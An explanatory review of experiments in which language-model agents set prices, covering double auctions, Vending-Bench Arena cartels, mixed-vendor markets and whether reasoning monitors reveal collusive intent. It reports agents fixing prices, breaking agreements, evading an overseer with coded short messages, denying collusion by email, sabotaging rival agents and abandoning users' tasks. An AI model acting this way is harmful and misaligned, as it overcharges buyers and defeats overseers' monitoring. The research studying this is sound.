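Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, compared the same market with and without messages. In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid is at least as high as an asking price. Five buyers and five sellers, all language-model agents, traded metal for 30 rounds, at most one lot each per round. Each lot cost its seller $80 and was worth $100 to its buyer. Sellers were prompted to maximize their company's profit and to balance high margins against making sales.

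In one version, each seller could also message all the other sellers every round. The prompt didn't suggest using the messages to collude, though the researchers expected capable models to take being able to message each other as a hint. They ran ten sessions of each version. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of the number of trades, calculated by dividing the sellers' profit by the average margin. The maximum possible is 150.

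| Version | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Trades (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages, with an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages, with pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

When the sellers could message each other, they asked for higher prices, and their asks became more alike as the session went on. The average trade price rose by almost $3, but the 95 percent intervals overlap, so chance could explain the difference. The sellers also seem to have earned less in total, because they held out for prices that buyers wouldn't pay, but profits varied too much between sessions to be sure. If the estimates are roughly right, the buyers' total gain fell by more than half, mostly because of trades that never took place. If the sellers did earn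 less, this would not count as collusion under the definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, which requires the colluding agents to gain.

Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between cost and value. But with five lots and five buyers, any price between $80 and $100 would clear the market. A price slightly above $90 is therefore weak evidence of collusion by itself, and the differences between versions are more informative.

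The researchers also had a second model score the sellers' private reasoning for signs of coordination, and the scores were higher when sellers could send messages. The model gave consistent scores when it judged the same text again, but that doesn't show the scores are correct. Sellers who receive messages from each other also have more reason to write about each other, which could raise the scores even without more coordination.

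### An overseer and a demanding boss

In the version with an overseer, the prompt warned sellers that a new system was monitoring their messages and that they would lose their trading licences if they colluded. Another agent read the messages each round. Once it gave the messages the highest score for collusion, sellers could send no more than five characters at a time for the rest of the session. Some sellers still tried to coordinate with messages such as "wait" or a downward arrow. Before the restriction, one seller planned to appear open to sharing information "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

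The average trade price was about $4 lower than with unmonitored messages. It is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the warning, because the five-character limit left the agents barely able to communicate. The price was also close to the price without messages, as one would expect if the limit caused most of the difference.

Pressure from a superior had a larger effect. The sellers read a message from their CEO saying that management was tracking the average price of their completed trades, and that a seller without healthy margins would be "decommissioned". Trade prices rose to about $96, with or without the overseer. Sellers wrote to each other about unity and discipline even while nobody was buying. But because management was tracking average price, a seller that made one sale at $97 would score better than one that made ten at $90. Each seller therefore had a reason to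 keep its price high even if all the others cut theirs. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the sellers may have kept their asks high without colluding.

### A back-channel and a public board

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a simpler pricing experiment. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand market with three to eight agents, each of which paid the same wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they began to collude in the first round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches, which amounts to proposing to divide the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. The agents that Fish and colleagues tested, which could not communicate and competed in a different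 market, took a few dozen rounds to reach high prices.

After the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching is weak evidence for it. Sellers with identical costs may also charge identical prices, just above 10, when they compete hard. The price level or a forced price cut could distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic reports neither, and it doesn't give the number of runs. The experiment shows that agents will quickly propose a cartel when they have a private channel, but not how much the channel raised prices.

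Communication doesn't always lead agents to cooperate. When Anthropic let agents communicate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic attributes such results to the similarity of agents built on the same model. That similarity may help copies of a model agree on a price, but it could also lead them to abandon that price at the same time.

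A separate experiment in the same research, unrelated to pricing, led to sabotage. Three copies of a model received conflicting orders to rewrite one program in three different languages. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts to shut down each other's work. Communication often helped. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents left notes explaining their instructions, agreed to a truce and asked for a human to step in. But a peaceful agreement between agents can still go against a user's interests. In several runs with a model called Mythos 5, the agents held a performance contest, and the losers gave up the task their own users had set.

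### Vending-Bench Arena

The best-known examples of language-model cartels come from Andon Labs, an AI safety-testing company. In its Vending-Bench simulation, a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, pay and trade with each other. They use human pseudonyms, so no agent knows which model it is dealing with.

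In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 at running vending machines. According to Claude World, it persuaded all three to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* mentions an agreement with only one rival, on bottled water. In an email quoted by Inc., Opus 4.6 told one competitor that it was already coordinating with another, which may explain the difference. Futurism reports that when the price of water rose to $3, the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" Futurism's figures of five runs and an average balance of about $8,000 come from the solo version, so they don't show how often a cartel formed.

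Later rounds had different models and different results.

| Arena round | Competitors | Who proposed fixing prices | What the others did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | One or more agreed |
| June 2026, five runs | Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Only Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 accepted proposals, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Both agreed |

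The June results come from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this wide would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did. After adjusting for this, Andon Labs found that Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than twice as high.

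Knowing which company developed a model does not reliably predict how its agents will behave. GPT-5.5 refused every cartel proposal in June, but a newer OpenAI model made one in July. The Arena has no version without email to compare against, so it can show whether agents propose cartels but not how much higher prices are as a result.

### Is "whatever it takes" an ordinary goal?

Fish and colleagues used instructions in their tests that a shop owner might write without hesitation. Vending-Bench used less restrained instructions, telling the model to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance" (Manthorpe, 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6*). Some versions went further. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Andon Labs' tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, quotes an Arena prompt under which only the most profitable agents may continue operating after a year, while the others "will be shut down".

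These instructions don't mention prices or collusion, and people do talk to employees this way. But a model can reasonably interpret "whatever it takes" as permission to break rules it would otherwise follow, so a cartel formed under such a prompt is weaker evidence about agents with ordinary instructions. The threat of shutdown also changes the agents' incentives. An agent that has to outrank its rivals gains nothing from a deal that raises everyone's profit equally, and does better by persuading the others to hold a high price and then undercutting them.

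However, agents can collude without strongly worded instructions. Anthropic's pricing agents had only a goal of individual profit, and the sellers in the double auction coordinated before anyone threatened them. A strong goal doesn't always lead to collusion either, since GPT-5.5 turned down every invitation to collude when it was competing for the highest balance.

### Do the agents keep to the deal?

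Agents that can talk to each other do not always keep the agreements they make. In the July round, the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece 2026, quoting TechCrunch).

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, which gives each machine an incentive to undercut the others. Suppose three machines all charge $2.15 a bottle and split 300 customers equally. Each would sell 100 bottles and make a $65 profit. If one machine cut its price to $2.14, it could sell all 300 bottles and make $192, as long as it had the stock and its rivals didn't respond.

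According to TechFeed, Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. These balances reflect a whole simulated year of trading, so they don't show how much Sol gained by undercutting the others.

Other deals lasted longer. Opus 4.8 agreed to one proposal, raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent and later wrote that "the collusion held perfectly". It also frequently threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price. Most of the language-model agents that Tran and Yu tested without communication did not punish a price cut, so email seems at least to make threats explicit. But a threat is easy to send and doesn't show that the agent would have carried it out.

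### Agents that recognise collusion

In several cases, the agents wrote explicitly about collusion. Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Before joining a cartel, Opus 4.8 asked in its reasoning whether another agent might report it, and concluded that the simulation allowed price coordination. On another occasion, it declined a deal as risky and "probably against the rules". Andon Labs contrasts this behavior with that of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rejected collusion on ethical grounds.

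Emails like these would give an investigator evidence of an agreement, which tacit collusion doesn't leave behind, but they can also mislead anyone who reads nothing else. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes a case in which Fable 5 refused by email to fix prices, while its private reasoning favoured matching competitors' higher prices over undercutting them. Matching a public price is usually lawful, but the buyers might have paid as much as they would have under a cartel.

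### Agents that suspect a test

Several of these models worked out that their customers weren't real. Manthorpe reports this of Opus 4.6, and Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 was often aware of it. This awareness could make an agent more willing to fix prices if it concludes that nobody will be hurt, or less willing if it suspects that the simulation includes a hidden penalty. Opus 4.8's reasoning contains examples of both. Running the same market with and without clues that it is artificial would show which effect is larger.

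A simulated seller also faces no real court or competition authority. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) warns that the result doesn't prove Opus 5 would act the same way in a live business.

Awareness of the simulation can't be the whole explanation. If Fable 5 had treated everything in the simulation as harmless, it should also have been willing to commit insurance fraud, but it refused to in the same kind of test, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect more than misconduct that does serious harm, but cautions against reading too much into one evaluation.

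## Does coordination survive when the agents differ?

Coordination often survives when the agents differ, but the result depends on which agents meet. In most pricing experiments, every seller runs the same program with the same instructions, because this lets the experimenter change one thing at a time. But copies can keep prices high by coincidence, as the two UCB programs probably did. Real sellers buy software from different suppliers and give it different goals and data. Lee points out that these differences could make coordination harder or easier. Sellers who can't communicate have to find a common price and predict how rivals will respond to a cut, and both are easier when the rival follows the same rule. But if one model tends to keep prices high and another tends to follow, the two together could charge more than either does with copies of itself.

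### Patience, data and size

Keppo and colleagues varied one difference between agents at a time in the market with a Nash price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.93. Most of their agents used an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output). They ran each combination ten times. A run ended when prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

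| Sellers | Final price | Above 1.47 | Periods until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Two patient, one without data on its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| One patient, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% | Never |
| One patient, one Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% | Never |
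| Two patient, one with a 14-billion-parameter model | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% | Never |

Where prices never settled, the table gives the lowest price in the last period, averaged over the runs.

An impatient agent, with a discount factor of 0, ignores future profits, so the threat of a later price war doesn't affect its choices. In theory one such agent is enough to bring both prices down to the Nash price, but the mixed pair stayed above it. In a run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60. Against a rival charging 1.65, the demand formula gives about 1.55 as the most profitable price for a single period. An agent that considers only current profit can therefore charge well above the Nash price, as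 long as its rival does.

In Keppo and colleagues' study, the difference in patience between the agents seems to have had little effect of its own. The mixed pair's price was 1.62, almost the same as 1.64, the midpoint between the price with two patient agents and the price with two impatient ones. Keppo and colleagues conclude that a difference in patience disrupts coordination, but replacing a patient agent with an impatient one also makes the market less patient overall.

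In a smaller check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per combination, two patient agents charged 2.31, two impatient ones 1.05, and a mixed pair 2.00. This time the mixed price was well above the midpoint. The patient pair had also charged more than the monopoly price. If both firms charge 2.31, the demand formula gives a collusion index of only about 0.14, compared with about 0.97 if both charge 2.00. Replacing one patient agent with an impatient one lowered the price but probably made the sellers much more profitable.

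The theory behind the data experiment is that a firm is more tempted to undercut a rival that may not notice. Let G be the one-period gain from a cut, L the profit lost in each period of the price war that follows, and ρ the probability that the rival notices. Keppo and colleagues' condition for holding the high price is then

δ ≥ G / (G + ρL)

At the monopoly price in this market, G is about 0.074 for the best cut and L is about 0.115. The discount factor has to be at least 0.39 if the rival notices every cut, and at least 0.56 if it notices half of them. At the agents' discount factor of 0.95, the rival would need to notice only one cut in thirty.

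The agent without data on its rival could have detected a price cut from its own sales. Demand in this market is not random, so a drop in sales at an unchanged price would have revealed the cut. In the run described in detail, the agent instead chose 1.60, citing the lack of data, and stayed there. Its rival tried 1.65, got no response, and settled at 1.55. Keppo and colleagues did not test a pair in which neither agent could see the other's prices, so it is unclear whether prices fell because the data was unequal or because there was less of it.

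Keppo and colleagues attribute the low prices against Q-learners to a failure of communication. The language-model agent tried to invite cooperation by holding its price steady, but the Q-learner kept jumping between prices. However, each Q-learner had trained with another Q-learner, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that Q-learners trained this way lose most of their coordination even when paired with a new Q-learner. The low prices may therefore be due more to the unfamiliar partner than to the difference in algorithms. The Q-learners that continued to learn had only 1,000 periods to adjust, which is very few for Q-learning.

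The difference in model size hardly changed the price, though the agents took more than twice as long to settle. In the detailed run, the larger model held a fairly steady price while the smaller one tried different prices and gradually moved to between 1.80 and 1.85. The larger model then charged 1.75, which by the demand formula would earn it about 0.34 per period, compared with 0.30 for a rival at 1.80. Both models come from the same family and learned from the same larger DeepSeek model, so they differ only mildly compared with models from different vendors.

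The figures for three or more sellers need an adjustment because the Nash price, which is the competitive level here, falls as sellers join. It is about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Actual prices were about 46, 23 and 15 percent above these levels, respectively. Coordination still weakened as the number of sellers rose from three to five, but prices with five sellers were not close to the competitive level when the runs ended. The three sellers' price of 2.00 is exactly the monopoly price for three firms. It is also a round number, which may have made it easier to agree on.

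### Models from four vendors

Lee used the four-firm market with a Nash price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The agents ran on the cheapest models from four vendors, with reasoning at its lowest setting: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Of the 11 markets, four used a single model, six used two models with two firms each, and one used all four models. Lee ran each market 20 times for 200 periods and measured the last 50. Unlike Keppo and colleagues, Lee let every run continue to the end, because a pilot had shown that stopping early would miss later price changes, more so for some models than for others.

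In markets with a single model, the average collusion index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. DeepSeek's runs were split, with half ending near the Nash price. GPT's prices never settled. They drifted above the monopoly price in 14 of the 20 runs and fell below cost in two, so the negative index doesn't mean that its agents competed. In four of the Gemini runs, prices froze at 3.00, where each firm earned less than half its Nash profit. The Gemini agents described this as a stable, cooperative outcome.

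Lee compares each mixed market with the average of the single-model markets for the models in it.

| Firms in the market | Collusion index | Average of the same models alone | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 of 20 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 of 20 |
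| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 of 20 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 of 20 |

Over all runs, the index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the seven individual effects passes Lee's main test, and only two pass a second test: the rise in the markets with Gemini and Claude and, narrowly, the fall in the market with all four models. The direction of the effects is more suggestive. The index was above the average in all three pairings with Gemini and below it in all the others, although the result for Gemini and GPT reversed between two batches of runs.

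Lee attributes this pattern to the models' opening prices and to when they stopped adjusting them. Every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50. All the models adjusted their prices often in the first 30 periods, but after that Gemini changed its price in only 8 percent of periods and Claude in 3 percent. Prices in a market with Gemini therefore tended to start high and stay there. In the early periods, DeepSeek responded to almost two thirds of new undercuts by cutting its own price, which brought Claude's price down before Claude stopped adjusting.

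This explanation is plausible, but Lee didn't test it by changing the opening prices. Those prices may also depend on the prompt, which allowed prices from 0 to 5, since Claude opened at exactly the midpoint. If the explanation is right, high prices in these markets result more from inertia than from the threat of punishment. After the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude firms responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices only about one time in five.

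Their partners could therefore charge slightly less without starting a price war. In the markets that Gemini shared with DeepSeek, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms 1.79. This six-cent difference gave the DeepSeek firms an index of 0.87 and the Gemini firms 0.59. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini raised prices the most but earned the least of the three models that colluded. In the market with all four models, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek, but Gemini was still third. Lee warns that a regulator looking for the firm that led prices up would find one that gained little from it.

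### Setting a high price and undercutting it

Bichler and colleagues found similar roles when they paired different deployments of one model, Gemini 3 Flash. Their market was winner-takes-all, with a cost of 0.10 and a maximum price of 0.36. A history agent faced a summary agent that chose its prices every period.

When each agent could see the other's prices, both raised their prices to the top of the range after about 45 periods. In the last 100 periods, the history agent always charged 0.36. The summary agent matched it two thirds of the time and otherwise went one step lower, which won it every sale in those periods. It earned 66 percent of the profit, and the history agent never retaliated. In a second run, the summary agent couldn't see its rival's price. The history agent set a high price, and the summary agent learned to sell just below it. The history agent then undercut briefly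 to win back customers before returning to the high price. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern anchor-and-harvest. The market price averaged about 0.26, still far above the competitive level.

Identical summary agents had priced competitively in this market, although they chose prices less often and had different instructions. The results for mixed markets come from single runs, and which agent took most of the profit varied. When the history agent faced an agent that named a single price but read a summary of the market's history, the rival took 86 percent of the profit. When GPT-5.6 Terra with moderate reasoning replaced Gemini, the history agent took 96 percent. Mixed markets with three firms ended at or near competitive prices.

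Matches against simpler programs show that a partner can sustain a high price or bring it down. One program raised its price a step after any sale and lowered it after a period without one. The history agent began to match the program's price in the third period. Equal prices split the sales, so the program made a sale every period and kept raising its price, and both reached the maximum in period 21. A learning algorithm called coin betting used the history agent's posted price to work out what every other price would have earned. It stayed one or two steps below the history agent and took 71 percent of the profit. After about 200 periods the history agent gave up its high price, and both ended at about 0.19.

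### Which differences matter

Two very different programs can therefore reach the maximum price together, so using different algorithms is not enough to prevent coordination. High prices survive when one agent holds them and the others follow closely, even if the followers earn more. The leader may have little reason to stop, since Gemini firms that lost customers to DeepSeek still earned far more than they would have at the Nash price. Coordination breaks down when an agent keeps undercutting until the leader gives up, as coin betting did, or when an agent's prices never settle, as happened with GPT-5 nano. An agent that ignores attempts to raise the price can also keep it low, as the agent without data on its rival did.

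Differences in cost may also give firms different roles. *Institutional AI*, which mainly tested ways to prevent collusion, included pairs of firms that sold the same two products and could divide the market between them. It used a scale from 0 to 4 to measure how far the firms' specialisation, and one firm's dominance of each product, exceeded the Nash outcome. Without rules against collusion, pairs with the same model averaged 2.80 to 3.20, and pairs that combined models from OpenAI, Google and xAI averaged 2.93 to 3.60. With 15 runs per pair, these ranges are too close to show that mixing vendors helped or hindered coordination. Each firm had a product it could make more cheaply, so perhaps the models didn't need to reason alike to work out how to divide the market.

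Keppo and colleagues read the German petrol results as a sign that coordination may need similar programs, but nobody knows which programs those stations used.

Testing models against copies of themselves would have predicted the results of Lee's mixed markets poorly. Under the same instructions, the Claude firms had an index of 0.79 among themselves, 0.95 alongside Gemini, 0.27 alongside DeepSeek and 0.16 in the market with all four models. DeepSeek looked fairly harmless among its own copies but reached 0.87 alongside Gemini. The same problem arises outside pricing whenever an agent's conduct depends on what its partners do, because a test against copies covers only one kind of partner.

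Testing every combination would soon become impractical as the number of models grows. Four models can fill four places in 35 ways, of which Lee tested 11, and ten models can fill them in 715. A more manageable test would put each agent with a few different partners, such as one that holds a high price, one that always undercuts and one that never settles on a price. Lee expects the ranking of these models to be out of date within months, so the tests would need repeating whenever a seller or one of its rivals changes models.

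## Where does the collusion come from if no designer intended it?

The Claude agents in Lee's markets kept prices high with one partner and much lower with another under the same instructions. A pricing agent's behavior therefore depends on more than what its designer wrote. Four things could raise prices without anyone intending it: a goal that counts the firm's profit but not the effect on buyers; the program's learning rule; the information and memory it receives; and, in language models, ideas learned from human writing about business. Experimenters can partly separate the effects of these by changing one at a time.

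### The goal

When Keppo and colleagues changed only the time horizon in the prompt, impatient agents charged the Nash price and patient agents charged much more. Bad arithmetic is unlikely to explain the higher price, because when the researchers gave the same model the demand formula for a single period, with unfamiliar numbers, competing sellers came within 5 percent of the correct price in 88 of 100 decisions.

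Both versions of this goal ignore buyers. The demand formula shows what would happen if the goal included them. Suppose each of two agents maximises its own firm's profit plus half of the consumer surplus. Their goals then add up to the two firms' profits plus the whole consumer surplus, a total that is highest when the price equals the cost of 1. If the agents met only once, each would charge about 1.24. If they met repeatedly, both could better achieve their goals by lowering prices together. Coordination between such agents would help buyers, so the harm in the pricing experiments comes from combining coordination with a goal that ignores buyers.

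However, rewriting an agent's goal doesn't always change its conduct in the intended direction. The position paper *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested a small DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters, a reasoning model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Two copies played 20 runs of 300 periods under each instruction.

| Instruction | Average price | Collusion index |
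|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit, with an explicit request to collude | 1.78 | 0.61 |
| Minimise price | 1.32 | −0.64 |
| Minimise profit | 1.28 | −1.79 |
| Maximise demand | 1.84 | 0.03 |

An agent told to maximise demand should charge as little as it can, but the agents given this goal charged more than those told to maximise profit. The paper suggests that the model tends not to sacrifice profit, whatever its instructions. But these agents earned only about the Nash profit, so confusion seems a likelier explanation.

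### The learning rule

To isolate the effect of the learning rule, an experimenter can change how a program updates its estimates while keeping its goal and market the same. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes did this by having short-sighted Q-learners also update their estimates for prices they hadn't charged, and prices fell to the competitive level. An earlier version of Banchio and Mantegazza's paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), shows why this happens in a market with two prices. With the extra updates, learning can settle only at the low price, and it does so from any starting point.

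Collusion can also depend on the timing of price changes. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) studies Q-learners with no memory of earlier prices, which can switch to the high price together if both move at the same moment. When only one can move at a time, the program that tries the high price faces a rival still charging the low one, so cooperation doesn't resume. Klein's programs also took turns and still reached high prices, but each could see its rival's current price and respond to it.

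An engineer might choose any of these rules because it is simple or fast, without thinking about buyers at all.

### Information and memory

Researchers can test whether the information agents receive contributes to collusion by hiding the rival's prices or replacing the record of past periods with a summary. Keppo and colleagues hid the rival's prices from one of two agents, Bichler and colleagues tried both changes on identical agents, and prices fell in each case. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to examine how a firm deploys its agent as well as the prompt and the model.

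The role of memory depends on the model. Unlike Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents, the DeepSeek-R1 agents in the position paper kept no files of plans and insights. They still charged well above the Nash price, perhaps because they could work out a plan from the market history each time. Deleting an agent's notes may therefore do little to lower prices if the model reasons at length and still has access to that history.

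### What language models learned from people

GPT-4 had already learned that lower prices increase sales, so Garra attributes the difference in results between Fish and colleagues' two prompts to the strategic frame the agents apply to the market. If Garra is right, the wording of the prompts brought out ideas the model had already learned.

Testing this directly requires changing what a model has learned while keeping its instructions the same. Lu and colleagues came close to this when they trained GPT-4o further on 400 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with choices that were either selfish or "moral", and then put the resulting agents in the two-firm pricing market.

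| Agents | Average price, prompt stressing long-run profit | Average price, prompt stressing undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary GPT-4o agents | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two agents with selfish training | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two agents with moral training | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Each figure comes from only three runs. If the differences are real, brief training on another game was enough to change prices. Under the long-run prompt, selfish training removed about a third of the ordinary model's increase over the Nash price. The other two thirds remained, so excessive cooperativeness can't be the whole explanation for the higher prices.

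The agents with moral training charged less than the selfish ones, which is puzzling because their training rewarded choices that would work out well if everyone made them. If "everyone" means the two sellers, this training should raise prices, because both earn more when both charge more. Under the demand formula, two agents that gave equal weight to their actual profit and to the profit they would earn if the rival copied their price would charge about 1.71, even if they met only once. The model may have taken buyers into account, or it may have learned something else from the examples. Either way, the label on training data doesn't establish which goal a model has learned from it.

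The position paper took the opposite approach, removing the business language and presenting pricing as a symbolic mathematics problem. The average price rose to 2.83, far above the monopoly price, and each firm earned about a third of its Nash profit. A fuller description of how the variables were related brought the price down only to 2.39. The model also chose prices less sensibly when it had no competitor. Without the business language, the model was evidently much less competent, so the experiment can't show what its ideas about business contribute to collusion. A cleaner test would train two models that differed only in whether they had read about competition between firms, but that would be expensive.

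### Is this a failure of alignment?

People often call an AI system aligned if it does what people want, but *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) points out that this doesn't specify which people. It calls a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it also takes account of externalities, the benefits and costs to everyone else.

In these terms, two agents that earn their firms close to the monopoly profit are directly aligned, and the buyers' loss is an externality. Making the agents more obedient to their owners wouldn't help the buyers. Society would have to change what the owners want, for example with fines, or require agents to have a goal that gives weight to buyers' interests.

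One can object that the firm wanted lawful profit and got something else. This is convincing for explicit collusion, because an owner whose agent emails a rival to agree on a minimum price may be prosecuted, with the email as evidence. It is less convincing for tacit collusion, which is lawful in most countries. The owner could complain only about something like damage to the firm's reputation, and many owners would be pleased with the result.

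AI researchers use the term reward misspecification for a goal that omits something important. High prices set by competent agents fit this description. If a cleaning robot breaks its owner's crockery because its reward counts only clean floors, the owner suffers and has a reason to correct the reward. But a shop owner whose agent overcharges customers profits from the omission, and so has no such reason to correct it.

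Other results look more like cases where an agent learned a different goal from the one it was given. GPT-4o cooperated more than self-interest would justify, even though its instructions put profit first. Some of Lee's Gemini agents held an unprofitably high price and described this as stable cooperation. But an agent that pursues profit and is mistaken about how to get it would behave the same way. Experimenters could distinguish these explanations by showing the agent clear evidence that a lower price earns more and seeing whether it lowers its price.

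The two UCB programs that became stuck near the maximum price don't fit either description. They had the right goal but lacked data on undercutting. Each program failed its owner by not undercutting the other, yet both owners earned far more than they would have from programs that competed. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a related ambiguity in Q-learners that stop experimenting after a limited time. Their high prices can be stable whether or not they are an equilibrium. If they are not, at least one firm could gain by changing its strategy alone. Whether an agent serves its owner well therefore depends on what it is compared with. It may earn less than a better agent would at the rival's current price, but more than a better agent would if the rival improved too.

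All these cases involve social misalignment, because buyers pay too much in each. Some also involve direct misalignment, and correcting it would lower prices. Selfish training did this to some extent for GPT-4o, and better information would probably do it for the UCB programs. But an owner would find nothing to correct where each agent's strategy is already the best reply to the other's, as in about half of Calvano and colleagues' sessions.

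### Can anyone read intent in an agent's reasoning?

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested whether a language model's chain of thought shows if it means to collude, using nine models in a two-firm market and eight of them in a three-firm market. They compared the influences each agent described in its reasoning with those they could detect in its conduct. In the two-firm market, a separate model extracted claims such as "my rival's price affects my sales" from the reasoning, and statistical tests checked whether earlier values of one quantity helped to predict another. The last column of the table gives the resulting score, where 1 is a perfect match.

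| Model | Collusion index, two firms | Collusion index, three firms | Match between reasoning and conduct, two firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Five other open models | All negative | All negative (four tested) | 0.67 to 0.86 |

Across the nine models, collusion had no clear relationship to how accurately a model's reasoning described the influences on its prices. GPT-5's reasoning was the most accurate, and it still earned well above the Nash profit. Lee and Park also used keywords to classify each agent's stated attitude as competitive, cooperative or neutral, and compared it with whether the agent priced below, above or close to its rival's last price. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, wrote of cooperating and priced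 accordingly. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring a model's reasoning isn't enough by itself to prevent collusion.

The results count mainly against a monitor that looks for mismatches between reasoning and conduct. Someone who only read Sonnet's reasoning would have found cooperative language, although wanting to avoid a price war hardly proves wrongdoing. Mistral 7B is a clearer problem for such a reader, because it earned slightly more than the Nash profit without using any cooperative language.

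Sonnet's low accuracy score may also reflect a limit of the statistical tests, which can detect a response only if prices move. If two agents hold a high price without interruption, the tests can detect almost nothing, even if each agent would retaliate against a cut. The attitude measure has a similar weakness, because two firms that both stay at 1.90 count as neutral. A forced price cut would be better evidence of how the agents respond to each other.

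In the position paper, researchers intervened inside the model instead. They replayed recorded games to find the 50 moments that most increased later collusion and the 50 that most reduced it. They then used the model's internal activity at these moments to calculate a "steering vector", a direction that separates the two groups. Adding this vector with one sign while the model wrote its reasoning lowered the average price to 1.49, close to the Nash price. Adding it with the opposite sign raised the collusion index to 0.78, the highest in the paper. But when a copy of the model read the reasoning and estimated the probability of collusion, its average estimate stayed between 32 and 34 percent. A panel of seven judge models couldn't detect the change either.

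This shows that a model's reasoning can fail to match its conduct, but not how often that happens without steering, which might itself cause the mismatch. The reasoning did change noticeably when the prompt told the agents to collude. A separate score for whether the reasoning favoured higher prices also rose with steering, so someone reading the reasoning could have learned something about what the agents would charge. Learning whether they were colluding would have been much harder, because an independent seller may also have good reasons to raise its price.

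### Does it matter why prices are high?

Keppo and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter much for policy whether an agent worked out a strategy or repeated something from its training text, because high prices harm buyers either way. They deliberately leave that question open in their study. They add that nobody can verify how human executives coordinate either, and that enforcement targets conduct rather than thought.

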